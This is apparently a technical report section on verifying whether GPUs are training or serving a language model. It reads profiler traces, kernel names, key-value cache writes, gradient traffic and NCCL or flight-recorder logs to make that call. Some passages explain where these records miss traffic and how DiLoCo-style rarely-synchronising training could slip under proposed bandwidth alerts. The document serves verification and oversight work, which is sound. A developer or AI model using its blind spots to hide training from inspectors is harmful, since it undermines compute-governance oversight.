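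After the last layer and before the backward pass, the model predicts the next token, which produces a matrix with a row for each prediction and a column for each token in the model's vocabulary. AMD's *Analyze traces with the TraceLens SDK* (2026) includes a training trace where this matrix has 73,728 rows and 128,256 columns. Training usually needs a prediction at every position in the text, because the program compares each one with the actual next token. Serving normally needs a prediction only at the end of each sequence, so the matrix has far fewer rows.

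If the profiler also records memory use, training appears as a repeated rise and fall in memory. The forward pass keeps its intermediate results because the backward pass needs them to compute dW, and the backward pass frees them as it goes. In the forum table, the forward passes add 15.09 gigabytes over five steps and the backward passes free 15.02, or about 3 gigabytes each per step. A serving program may keep a key-value cache, but it can usually discard a layer's other intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them.

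In the same table, the ratio between forward and backward arithmetic is also close to the expected one. Forward passes through linear layers with a bias use "aten::addmm", while the backward pass uses plain "aten::mm". The table lists 840 calls to "aten::addmm", with 0.49 trillion operations, and 1,795 calls to "aten::mm", with 1.02 trillion. The ratio isn't exact, probably because some forward layers have no bias and so also use "aten::mm".

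### Recomputation

Storing every intermediate result can take more memory than a GPU has. Many developers therefore store only some of them and rerun parts of the forward pass during the backward pass, a technique called activation recomputation or, in PyTorch's documentation, activation checkpointing. If the program repeats the whole forward pass, it performs eight operations per weight per token instead of six. An inspector who assumed six would then overestimate the number of training tokens by a third.

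The trace that Jassani and colleagues analyse seems to be an example. It comes from a Llama model trained with fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), a method in which each GPU stores a slice of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them. It contains 320 forward attention calls but only 160 backward ones, which suggests that each forward call ran twice. The most time-consuming matrix multiplications had these shapes:

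| Calls | Matrices multiplied | Result | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 24,576 × 8,192 and 8,192 × 28,672 | 24,576 × 28,672 | Gate and up, forward and recomputed |
| 320 | 28,672 × 24,576 and 24,576 × 8,192 | 28,672 × 8,192 | Gate and up, dW |
| 320 | 24,576 × 28,672 and 28,672 × 8,192 | 24,576 × 8,192 | Gate and up, dX |
| 160 | 24,576 × 8,192 and 8,192 × 28,672 | 24,576 × 28,672 | Down, dX |
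| 160 | 8,192 × 24,576 and 24,576 × 28,672 | 8,192 × 28,672 | Down, dW |

Jassani and colleagues give the shapes and counts but not the purposes, which follow from the design of a Llama layer. The attention calls processed three sequences of 8,192 tokens, so 24,576 is the total number of tokens. In the two dW rows, this number appears in both inputs but not in the result. The first and fourth rows have identical shapes, so shape alone can't distinguish them, even though one is a forward multiplication and the other a backward one. TraceLens lists them separately because its full report also accounts for each matrix's memory layout.

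The total number of multiplications fits this reading exactly. The matrix sizes match the version of Llama with 70 billion weights, which has 80 layers. If each layer has five weight multiplications, as in Kurzynski and colleagues' diagram of Llama, one training step would need 5 multiplications per layer for the forward pass, 10 for the backward pass and 4 for recomputation. Recomputation would need only 4 because the program can skip the down projection, whose output the backward pass doesn't use. That makes 19 per layer, or 1,520 for 80 layers. The output layer adds 3, making 1,523. Two training steps would need 3,046 multiplications, which is the number of "aten::mm" calls in the trace.

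An inspector who doesn't know the model's design can't do this calculation, but can still compare the number of forward and backward attention calls using only a summary table. The other AMD trace, with the 73,728-row matrix, has eight of each, so it shows no sign of recomputation.

TraceLens can also mark recomputed operations automatically. It searches for the PyTorch function that starts the recomputation and marks everything beneath it in the call stack (AMD, *Generate a PyTorch performance report*, 2026). This requires the Python call stacks, but an inspector can recognise training without these marks, because recomputation adds operations to the backward pass and removes none.

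### Gradient accumulation

Developers often want each update to reflect more data than their GPUs can process at once, so they split the batch into smaller pieces, run a forward and backward pass on each piece, and add up the gradients. The optimizer changes the weights only after the last piece. "AccumulateGrad" in a trace isn't a sign of this practice, because it also runs when an update follows every backward pass.

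Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded fine-tuning runs with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pieces per update. If each piece took two seconds and an update followed every sixteenth, a ten-second recording started at a random moment would catch an update only about one time in three. Every recording would still show a repeating cycle of forward and backward passes.

Some training software runs the weight update on the host processor to save GPU memory. The GPU's part of the trace may then contain no optimizer kernels, however long the recording is. It would still show gradients going to the host and new weights coming back, since profilers also record memory copies. Long pauses in computation can also be routine. Wang and colleagues found that computation mostly stopped while a program saved a copy of the model.

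An inspector should therefore not require an update before calling a workload training. Every backward pass that trains the linear layers contains dW multiplications, which show that the workload is computing gradients for the weights. An update is still worth looking for because it shows that the workload is using those gradients to change the model on that machine. If several minutes of backward passes contain no update, the inspector should ask how many pieces the developer accumulates and where the gradients go. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, produces fewer and smaller dW multiplications.

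### How long each phase takes

Kurzynski and colleagues measured the phases of training directly. They trained Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, under FSDP on a server with eight MI300X GPUs. Each run had ten warm-up iterations followed by ten recorded ones. One run had an optimizer phase, which updates the weights, at iteration 15, so only one of its ten recorded iterations included an update. The other run had no optimizer phase, so an inspector would see ten iterations with forward and backward passes but no change to the weights.

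The backward pass took the most time, followed by the forward pass. Matrix multiplications made up about 60% of the forward and backward time. The optimizer phase took very little time and consisted of many small kernels with large gaps between them. In the forum table, which comes from a different model and software, the update used 5 of 547 milliseconds of GPU time, or about 1%.

Kurzynski and colleagues also varied the number and length of the sequences. Matrix multiplications took longer in proportion to the number of tokens, and the time for forward attention grew with the square of the sequence length. The optimizer's operations always took about the same time, because the weights didn't change shape. If an inspector has traces of the same program with different batch sizes, a group of kernels that takes equally long in all of them is a good candidate for the optimizer update, even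 if the kernel names are uninformative.

The ratio of backward to forward time is a rougher guide than the arithmetic suggests. In the forum table, the compiled backward pass took 2.5 times as long as the forward pass. For attention alone, the arithmetic predicts a ratio of 2.5, and the measured ratio per call was 2.5 in the forum table, 1.8 in AMD's smaller trace and 1.6 in the one with recomputation. Kurzynski and colleagues found that backward attention was slower with one sequence than with two, despite having half as much work, which they attribute to poorly optimized code. One of the backward multiplications also ran 15–20% faster on a few GPUs than on the rest, apparently because there was less communication at the same time. An inspector shouldn't accept or reject a trace because of a small difference in this ratio.

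The experiment used a fairly small model on one server and did not try to overlap the forward and backward passes. Larger runs may not have separate phases to time. DeepSeek's published *profile data* includes a training trace in which the forward pass for one piece of the batch overlaps with the backward pass for another. Dividing such a trace into forward and backward parts by time alone would give the wrong answer. The inspector would have to sort the kernels one by one, using their links to framework operations and the shapes of the matrices.

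## Recognising prefill and decode when a model is serving users

A serving trace should contain no weight gradients and no optimizer update. A training trace might also lack them if someone cut it off at the right moment, so an inspector also needs positive signs of serving. The best signs are decode and the key-value cache, which ordinary training doesn't need.

### How a serving engine schedules requests

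A serving engine is the software that collects users' requests, runs the model and returns the answers. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, describes the loop that vLLM repeats for as long as it has requests:

1. The scheduler chooses which requests to work on and how many tokens to process for each.
2. The GPU runs one forward pass over all those tokens and picks the next token for each request whose prompt it has finished reading.
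3. The host adds the new tokens to the answers and removes requests that have finished.

The scheduler has a fixed token budget for each pass. It first takes requests that are already producing an answer, which normally need one token each, and gives the rest of the budget to waiting prompts. It also has to find room for each request in the key-value cache, which vLLM divides into blocks of 16 tokens, so a 17-token prompt takes two blocks. In this arrangement, called paged attention, the blocks for one request can be scattered around memory, and the attention kernel uses a table to find them.

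If the cache fills up, vLLM drops some requests and later recomputes their stored results, according to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*. The trace then shows extra prefill even though no new prompt has arrived.

vLLM joins the tokens from all the chosen requests into one long sequence before the forward pass. If 60 users are waiting for their next token when a 500-token prompt arrives, the weight multiplications have 560 rows. The current scheduler doesn't treat prefill and decode as separate modes. As vLLM explains, it only records how many tokens to process for each request. AMD's *Inference performance analysis in TraceLens* (2026) also describes a typical serving step as a mixture of the two.

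### What the kernels are called

vLLM's profiling guide includes a kernel summary from Nsight Systems. The "sm90" in some of the names refers to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

| Kernel name (shortened) | Work | Share of GPU time | Launches | Median duration (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sm90_xmma_gemm_bf16 (four versions) | Multiplies data by weights | 82.7% | 70,857 | 22–293 |
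| vllm::act_and_mul_kernel | Combines the gate and up projections | 5.0% | 18,912 | 9 |
| FlashAttnFwdSm90 | Attention | 4.1% | 21,312 | 20 |
| vllm::fused_add_rms_norm_kernel | Rescales data within and between layers | 2.6% | 37,824 | 3 |
| vllm::rotary_embedding_kernel | Adds information about each token's position | 1.9% | 18,912 | 4 |
| vllm::reshape_and_cache_flash_kernel | Writes to the key-value cache | 0.7% | 18,880 | 2 |

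The last kernel is the most useful to an inspector. For each token, attention computes a key, which is used to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and a value, which holds the information passed to them. This kernel stores both in the paged cache. Ordinary training has no later step that would read them. However, the kernel runs so quickly that a company could add it to a training program with almost no slowdown.

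The launch counts are also consistent with each other. The guide's example commands use Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. If the summary comes from that model, 18,912 launches at one per layer make 591 forward passes, and the cache-writing kernel ran in 590 of them. The pass without it could be the trial run vLLM makes at start-up, before it sets up the cache.

None of these kernel names shows whether a pass was prefill or decode. The most time-consuming multiplication kernel has a median duration of 144 microseconds but a mean of 590, which suggests that it ran in both small and large passes. "Fwd" in the attention kernel's name stands for forward, but the forward pass of training can use the same family of kernels.

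The attention kernel also depends on the chip and the engine. vLLM's *Attention Backend Feature Support* lists FlashAttention as the first choice for standard models on Hopper, and FlashInfer, another kernel library, on the newer Blackwell chips. SGLang's *Attention Backend* lists FlashAttention 3 as the default on Hopper and "trtllm_mha", from NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, on Blackwell. By default, both engines use the same backend for prefill and decode.

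Kernel names can distinguish prefill from decode in models with multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design that compresses the key-value cache. vLLM chooses their prefill and decode kernels separately. On Blackwell GPUs, it normally first tries FlashAttention for prefill and "FLASHINFER_MLA" for decode.

Decode can also appear in a trace as a pair of attention kernels. vLLM's own attention kernel, the default on AMD chips, can split the reading of a long cache among many blocks of threads, and a second, shorter kernel then combines their partial results (vLLM, 2026). Prefill has less need for this split because its many tokens already provide enough parallel work.

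Token sampling, the choice of the next token, is harder to recognise. The kernels in vLLM's summary account for 97% of GPU time, and none of them does sampling. Choosing the most likely token only requires finding the largest number in each row of predictions. Other methods turn the predictions into probabilities, discard unlikely tokens and pick one of the rest at random. An engine can do much of this with general-purpose kernels that other programs also use. An inspector should therefore look for small kernels that follow the output layer in every pass, whatever their names.

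Function names on the host can also be misleading. *PROFINFER* (Zou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) traces llama.cpp, an inference engine popular on personal devices. The engine's "llama_decode" function runs both prefill and decode. The tool records the batch size at each call, which is a better guide to the phase than the function name.

### Why decode waits for memory

A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token. A decode step for B conversations processes B tokens, so it does about 2B operations per weight. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the step does about B operations per byte of weights.

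At its peak, an H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, which is about 295 operations per byte. If a kernel does fewer operations than that for each byte it reads, the arithmetic units have to wait for memory.

The 8,192 × 8,192 layer from the previous section takes up 134 megabytes in 16-bit precision. These are the shortest possible times on an H100, leaving out the smaller amounts of data that go in and out:

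| Tokens in the pass | Arithmetic (microseconds) | Reading the weights (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 40 |
| 64 | 8.7 | 40 |
| 295 | 40 | 40 |
| 4,096 | 556 | 40 |

The GPU can read memory and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the multiplication takes. It takes about 40 microseconds for either one user or 64, and gets much longer only above about 295 users. Gordic describes the same pattern for a whole decode step, whose duration barely changes until the batch reaches a saturation size. A prefill of 4,096 tokens is well past that point.

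Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches than dense models to reach the same number of operations per byte of weights. They split part of each layer into many "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. If each token uses 8 of 128 experts, a batch of 128 tokens gives each expert an average of eight. The GPU then performs only about eight operations per byte of expert weights.

For small models and batches, the GPU may be waiting for the host CPU rather than for memory. *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (Vellaisamy, Turner and colleagues, 2025) linked framework operations to kernels in PyTorch traces of four small models. On NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a GPU with an Arm processor, the host remained the bottleneck at batch sizes up to four times larger than on ordinary A100 and H100 servers. So neither gaps between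 kernels nor a constant step time shows that memory is the limit.

### How large the key-value cache gets

Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel. Many models save memory by letting a group of heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. Take a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. In 16-bit precision, each token adds this much to the cache:

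2 (key and value) × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB

The cache for a conversation of 8,192 tokens therefore takes up 2.5 GiB. The model's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, so reading one such cache adds only about 2% to the data that a decode step reads. With 64 such conversations, the caches take up 160 GiB (172 gigabytes), more than the weights.

With a larger batch, the GPU does more operations per byte of weights it reads, because all the conversations share the weights, but not per byte of cache, because each conversation normally has its own. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, eight query heads share each key-value head, so the GPU uses each cached number eight times per decode step, with two operations each time. That is 16 operations on a two-byte number, or eight per byte, whatever the batch size.

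An inspector can also look at how kernel times change during decode. As a group of conversations gets longer, the attention kernels take more time in each decode step, while the weight multiplications take about the same time. When a long conversation ends, the attention time drops.

DeepSeek's latent attention is an exception to the low ratio of operations to bytes in decode. It stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, which all the heads share. With 128 heads on one GPU, the attention kernel does about 240 operations per byte, close to the point where an H100 is limited by compute instead of memory bandwidth. An inspector therefore can't assume that every decode kernel is limited by memory bandwidth.

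### Similar kernels in both phases

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (December 2025) compared prefill and decode directly in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most of the tests ran on a server with four A100 GPUs, and some ran on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and other devices. They used vLLM 0.9.2 with 16-bit weights and launched kernels individually instead of through CUDA graphs. The five tasks included chat, summaries and story writing, and the prompts ran in fixed batches of 4 to 16.

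The five most time-consuming kernels took more than 90% of the time in prefill and more than 85% in decode. They did matrix multiplication, attention or element-wise work such as rescaling. The mix was similar in both phases, and matrix multiplication took the most time in each. In one chat test on a single GPU, matrix multiplication took over 93% of the time.

The phases differed much more in how the kernels used the chip. In the part of each layer that holds most of the weights, the number of operations per byte fell from about 95 in prefill to about 8 in decode. The decode figure roughly agrees with the formula above, which gives 8 to 16 for the batches in the summary and chat tests. But the measured figures come from hardware counters, which a kernel trace doesn't include.

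An inspector who only sorts kernels into categories and compares their shares would therefore learn little about which phase is running. The mix also depends on the model and the length of the text, since attention takes a growing share of the time in both phases as the text gets longer. The difference was clearer in the mixture-of-experts model, where routing tokens to experts and other auxiliary work took 9–16% of the time in prefill and 19–28% in decode. However, this is only one model, and a different engine might handle routing more efficiently.

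Engineers who read their own traces have similar trouble. LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* (2026) warns that people can easily mix up prefill and decode when reading traces by hand. AMD's *When a Faster Kernel Doesn’t Speed Up Serving* says that sorting kernels by name can leave those that convert cache data in vague groups like "Elementwise" or "Others". AMD suggests that a language model propose rules for naming these kernels, and that engineers adopt a rule only after they find the matching path in the source code, which an inspector without the code couldn't do.

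### Telling prefill from a training forward pass

The number of rows in the weight multiplications distinguishes prefill from decode better than the kernel category does. By default, vLLM records call stacks but not input shapes, so an inspector would normally want to turn call stacks off and input shapes on.

Row counts don't always separate prefill from decode, because a short prompt has few rows too. In a test by Wang, Xiao and colleagues with Qwen2.5-32B on one A100, prefill for a 64-token prompt took 46 milliseconds, and decoding each token of the answer took about 45 milliseconds. In both cases the GPU had to read all the weights but do little arithmetic. Prefill for a 4,096-token prompt took 1.24 seconds.

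Long prompts create a different problem for the inspector, because their prefill looks like the forward pass of training. If a training batch and a group of prompts both contain 8,192 tokens, the weight multiplications in the same model have identical shapes, and the GPU may use the same kernels for them. The differences are in the surrounding events:

| | Training forward pass | Prefill | Decode |
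|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in weight multiplications | Thousands, usually the same in every pass | One per prompt token, so it varies | One per conversation |
| Writes to the key-value cache | No | Usually | Yes |
| Rows of predictions | Usually one per token | One per prompt | One per conversation |
| What follows | Backward pass | Decode or another prefill | Another decode step |

The backward pass is the most important difference between training and serving. An inspector who sees a few large forward passes and then a gap in the record shouldn't conclude that the machine was serving, even if the cache-writing kernel is present. A long, complete run of small decode steps is much better evidence because it shows a model producing text, though it doesn't show who received the text or what they used it for.

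### How engines mix the two phases

The table describes each phase on its own, but production engines rarely keep them so separate. vLLM uses all the techniques below, and SGLang's listed core features include continuous batching, chunked prefill and speculative decoding.

With continuous batching, the engine can replace a finished request at the next pass instead of waiting for the whole batch to finish. The number of rows in decode therefore changes as users come and go, whereas most training runs keep their row count constant. But a regular cycle is not enough to identify training, because serving can produce one too. Wang, Singh and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress and found that the requests tended to start and finish together, which produced a repeating cycle in the power readings.

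Grid sizes might substitute for missing input shapes, but they may become less useful for some attention kernels. vLLM describes a planned version of its attention kernel that always launches the same number of blocks and then reads from memory how much work each block should do.

Chunked prefill, which vLLM uses by default whenever possible, splits long prompts into pieces and processes them alongside decode. If each pass can process at most 2,048 tokens and 64 users are waiting for their next token, each pass has room for 1,984 prompt tokens, so a 10,000-token prompt takes six passes. Every weight multiplication in the full passes has 2,048 rows, which makes the 64 decode tokens hard to spot. Decode is easier to see when no prompts are waiting, because the multiplications shrink to 64 rows.

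An inspector should record at both busy and quiet times, in short sessions. According to vLLM's documentation, profiling slows serving significantly, and saving the traces for about 100 requests to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes about ten minutes on an H100. Benchmark traces are a poor substitute for recordings of real traffic. SGLang's lowest-level benchmark runs prefill and decode separately on a fixed batch, so its traces look much tidier than those from a busy server.

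Prefix caching makes prompts look shorter in a trace than they are. If several prompts begin with the same text, the engine can reuse the stored keys and values for that part, so a 10,000-token prompt may appear as a prefill pass over a few hundred tokens.

Speculative decoding makes decode look more like prefill. A small draft model, or a simpler method such as searching the earlier text for a similar passage, guesses the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one forward pass. It accepts a guess if it assigns that token at least as high a probability as the draft did. Otherwise, it accepts the guess with a probability equal to its own probability for the token divided by the draft's. At the first rejection, it picks a replacement token and discards the remaining guesses.

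To check three guesses per conversation, the large model processes four tokens, so 64 conversations produce 256 rows. The GPU then does about 256 operations per byte of weights, close to the H100's limit of 295. The model also makes a prediction at all four positions, so it produces more rows of predictions than in ordinary decode. SGLang runs this check through "forward_extend", the same function it uses for prefill, and uses "forward_decode" for ordinary decode and for the draft. An inspector who counted every "forward_extend" call as prefill would mistake part of the answer for new prompts. Repeated runs of a small draft model followed by one pass of the large model would point to speculative decoding instead.

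Some companies run prefill and decode on separate machines so that long prompts don't delay other users' answers. Prefill machines send their cache over the network, either directly or through a storage service, and decode machines load it before they continue generating. A trace from a decode machine may then contain hardly any large forward passes, and is easy to recognise as serving. A trace from a prefill machine contains almost nothing but large forward passes, so it can look like the forward half of a training run all day. The inspector should ask which machines receive the prefill machine's cache and record traces from both groups at the same time. If the prefill machine is serving users, decode for its prompts should begin on the other machines shortly after each transfer.

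## Reading the traffic between GPUs

GPUs send each other the key-value cache, and in training they also exchange gradients. There is one gradient for each weight, so an inspector can often recognise gradient traffic by its size.

### The basic exchanges

Most programs on NVIDIA chips exchange data through the company's NCCL library. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* describes the main operations:

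- In an all-reduce, every GPU receives the sum of all the GPUs' lists of numbers.
- In a reduce-scatter, the GPUs add up their lists in the same way, but each GPU receives only its own share of the sum.
- In an all-gather, each GPU contributes one piece and receives everyone's pieces in order.
- In an all-to-all, each GPU sends a different piece to every other GPU.

NCCL also has send and receive, which pass data from one GPU to one other.

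A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather gives the same result as an all-reduce, and the common "ring" method works this way. Suppose eight GPUs form a ring and each cuts its list into eight pieces. In each of seven rounds, every GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. Each GPU then has the finished sum for one piece, and seven more rounds pass the finished pieces around the ring. For n GPUs and a list of S bytes, each GPU sends:

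2 × (n − 1)/n × S bytes

AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* gives this formula, and half that amount for a reduce-scatter or an all-gather alone. NCCL and RCCL can also choose other methods, so the actual traffic may differ.

### What each form of parallelism sends

Developers can divide a model's work among GPUs in several ways, and large runs combine them. The training column below follows AMD's guide, and the serving column is derived by leaving out the backward pass.

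| Form of parallelism | What each GPU has | Exchange in training | Exchange in serving | Size depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A full copy of the model | All-reduce of gradients | None between copies | Weights |
| Sharded data (FSDP) | A slice of every layer | All-gather of weights in both passes, reduce-scatter of gradients | Rarely used | Weights |
| Tensor | Part of each weight matrix | All-reduce, or all-gather and reduce-scatter, in both passes | Same, forward only | Tokens |
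| Expert | Some of the experts | All-to-all in both passes | Same, forward only | Tokens |
| Pipeline | Some of the layers | Send and receive: results forward, gradients back | Results forward | Tokens |
| Context | Part of a long text | Send and receive in both passes | Same, forward only | Tokens |

The last column is the most useful to an inspector. The sizes of gradient and weight exchanges depend on the model and stay the same when the batch grows. The other exchanges carry intermediate results, so they grow with the number of tokens.

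The size of a single message can be ambiguous. In 16-bit precision, a 134-megabyte message could contain either the gradients for an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix or the intermediate results for 8,192 tokens in a model with a width of 8,192. The inspector can tell which by checking whether the message size changes with the batch size.

### A training step and a decode step compared

A model with 8 billion weights has 16 gigabytes of gradients in 16-bit precision. If it trains on eight GPUs with data parallelism, each GPU sends 2 × 7/8 × 16, or 28 gigabytes, per step by the ring formula. With FSDP, each GPU would send 14 gigabytes for each of the two all-gathers and 14 for the reduce-scatter, or 42 in total.

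PyTorch's standard software for data parallelism groups gradients into buckets of about 25 megabytes and sends each one when it is ready, while the backward pass is still running. The 16 gigabytes would then appear as about 600 messages rather than as one. The inspector would have to add up the sizes of the messages between two optimizer updates and compare the total with the number of weights.

For example, a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 might serve 64 conversations at once, with each weight matrix split among eight GPUs. In a decode step, each GPU computes a partial result for every conversation, and an all-reduce adds these up. The message contains 64 × 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, or exactly 1 MiB. The all-reduce runs twice per layer, once after attention and once after the down projection, so each decode step has 160 such messages.

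| | Data-parallel training | Tensor-parallel decode |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Gradients | Intermediate results |
| Data per step | 16 GB | 160 messages of 1 MiB |
| Sent by each GPU, with a ring | 28 GB | 0.29 GB |
| If the batch doubles | No change | Doubles |

Each GPU sends about 95 times as much data per step in the training example as in the decode example, but decode steps are much shorter. If a training step takes five seconds and a decode step takes 40 milliseconds, each GPU sends an average of 5.6 gigabytes per second in training and 7.3 in decoding. Total traffic inside a server is therefore a poor way to tell the two jobs apart.

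### Which patterns decide the matter

The best evidence of training is an all-reduce or reduce-scatter that covers the model's weights and recurs with each update. The FSDP cycle is also very good evidence. In this cycle, the GPUs gather each layer's weights before the forward pass, gather them again before the backward pass, and then reduce and scatter the gradients. An all-gather of weights is weaker evidence by itself, because a serving program could also store its weights in slices.

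Tensor-parallel all-reduces and expert all-to-alls occur in both training and serving. In the 80-layer model, a prefill pass and a training forward pass over 8,192 tokens would both produce 128 MiB messages. Training usually has four all-reduces per layer instead of two, because the backward pass also needs them, but to count them an inspector would have to know where each step begins and ends. Operation names don't help much either. Some tensor-parallel programs use reduce-scatter for intermediate results, so a reduce-scatter isn't necessarily an exchange of gradients.

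Pipeline traffic is more informative because it shows which way data moves. In training, each group of layers passes its results to the next and later receives gradients of the same size. Serving has no comparable return traffic, only the chosen tokens.

A lack of gradient traffic doesn't show that a machine was serving, because training on a single GPU produces none. A low-rank fine-tuning run that trains 40 million added weights exchanges only about 80 megabytes of gradients per update. With gradient accumulation, a data-parallel program may wait until the last piece of the batch to exchange gradients.

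### What the communication records contain

NCCL's debug log is the oldest of these records, but its default settings can easily produce a useless log. According to NVIDIA, the log's ordinary information covers only start-up and settings unless the user also selects the "COLL" category, which adds the collective calls. By default, only warnings have timestamps. An inspector's request should specify the COLL category and timestamps for the other messages.

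NCCL Inspector, a newer plugin, writes a structured record for each operation. According to NVIDIA's *Enhancing Communication Observability of AI Workloads with NCCL Inspector*, the record includes the group of GPUs, the operation, its sequence number, the message size, the duration and the bandwidth. NVIDIA designed the plugin to stay on during production training and inference, but it can miss operations if it writes records too rarely.

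The size field for a reduce-scatter evidently gives one GPU's share of the data. One of NVIDIA's sample records lists 2.1 gigabytes for a reduce-scatter among eight GPUs, but the bandwidth in the same record is correct only if the full data was eight times that size. An inspector who read the field as the total would underestimate the gradient data by a factor of eight.

NVIDIA's *Real-Time Performance Monitoring and Faster Debugging with NCCL Inspector and Prometheus* describes the live mode that NCCL 2.30 added to the Inspector plugin. This mode labels each measurement with the job, server, GPU, operation and group size, but gives the message size only as a range, such as 134–135 megabytes. The plugin keeps overwriting its output file, so only the database that collects the readings keeps a history. AMD's *Using the RCCL Inspector plugin* describes the same plugin for RCCL, AMD's equivalent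 library.

PyTorch's flight recorder keeps a list of recent exchanges in the host's memory to help engineers find out why a job got stuck. Pandya and Wang's *Flight Recorder for Debugging Stuck Jobs* shows that each entry contains the operation, its sequence number, the shapes and number formats of the input and output data, the name of the group, and the call stack. An inspector can learn more from the shapes than from a byte count. A matrix of 64 × 8,192 suggests intermediate results for 64 tokens, while a bucket of gradients is usually one long list.

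Companies may already run the flight recorder for their own purposes. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder* reports that Meta has the recorder save its records on a timeout for all jobs in most of its training systems. But the recorder normally keeps only the last 2,000 entries. In the decode example, with 160 exchanges per step, those entries cover about 12 steps, or half a second. A 32-layer model that trains with FSDP has about 96 exchanges per step, so the same buffer would cover about 20 steps. To cover a longer period, an inspector would need a larger buffer or repeated copies.

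Comparing records from different GPUs can also show whether any are incomplete. All the GPUs in a group have to call matching operations in the same order, or the program hangs. If seven GPUs recorded the 500th all-reduce and the eighth GPU's list skips from 499 to 501, part of the eighth record is missing.

Any of these records may miss some of the traffic. The debug log and the flight recorder contain the host's calls, so an exchange inside a CUDA graph may appear only once, when the program prepares the graph, and not each time the graph runs. Some serving engines, including vLLM, also have their own all-reduce kernels for small messages, which bypass NCCL.

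A kernel trace can fill some of these gaps if it covers every stream. *ARGUS* found that timing the default stream showed almost no communication, because NCCL uses its own streams. On recent AMD systems, the GPU's copy engines can move the data without a communication kernel, so the inspector should also ask for records of memory copies.

### Traffic between servers

Training and serving differ more clearly in the traffic that leaves the server, or group of servers, holding one copy of the model. Copies in training normally exchange gradients at every step, while copies that serve users don't need to exchange data with each other. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its 16-bit gradients total 1.3 terabytes, so at around ten seconds per step each copy would need to exchange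 roughly 10^11 bytes per second. A group of 72 GPUs serving the same model needs only about 10^6 bytes per second for prompts and answers.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the traffic between two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Training with FSDP averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, while text serving averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. They propose an alert above 1 megabyte per second or 2 gigabytes per hour, with some exception for loading a model.

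Those limits would cause false alarms in many production services. The cache for one 8,192-token conversation with a 70-billion-parameter model is 2.7 gigabytes, so a prefill machine would exceed the hourly limit by sending one such cache to a decode machine. If tensor parallelism extended across two servers, ordinary decode could send gigabytes per second between them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their four-GPU test left out features like these. An inspector using these limits would have to draw the boundary around all the machines that work on one answer.

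### Training that synchronises rarely

Some training methods exchange far less data than ordinary data parallelism. The best known is DiLoCo, which divides the GPUs into groups, each with its own copy of the model:

1. Each group trains alone for H steps, with its own data and an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW.
2. It subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference plays the role of a gradient.
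3. The groups average their differences, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the shared model.
4. Every group starts again from the updated weights.

Each exchange is still as large as the model, but there is only one every H steps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and H = 500, and traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining exchanges appeared as spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which their alert easily detected.

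Newer methods make the spikes smaller. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) divide the model into 24 fragments and synchronise one at each step, so each fragment is synchronised every 24 steps. This needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism. The results matched ordinary training in models of up to 9 billion parameters. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training.

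In the largest example, *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with up to 20 groups contributing at a time. Each group had at least eight B200 GPUs. The groups trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model. They sent only the largest changes, using two bits per value, which compressed the data more than 146 times. That compression implies that each group uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round, an average of 1.6 megabytes per second. This is barely above Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit, although each group also had to download the others' changes.

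The model did about as well as Llama 2 70B on several standard tests and slightly worse on others. The run took roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would require approval and monitoring under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement. So a training run large enough to be covered by that agreement can already be done with very little traffic between sites.

Synchronising less often still leads to a higher error than ordinary training, which synchronises at every step. *AutoLoCo* (2026) reduced the number of exchanges in a test run from DiLoCo's 100 to 73 and reached a slightly lower error, 2.784 instead of 2.802, but ordinary training reached 2.723. A developer who wanted to avoid detection might well accept the higher error.

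These methods also change where an inspector has to look. In Lidin and colleagues' work, the groups exchanged files through a cloud storage service, and Google's system copies the weights to the host, where ordinary processors combine them. Neither exchange would appear in a log of GPU collectives. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact synchronisation of all groups with an approximate one, and *SPICE* (2026) has each group send a small selection of its weights to a few others. With either method, an inspector may find no all-reduce across the whole run.

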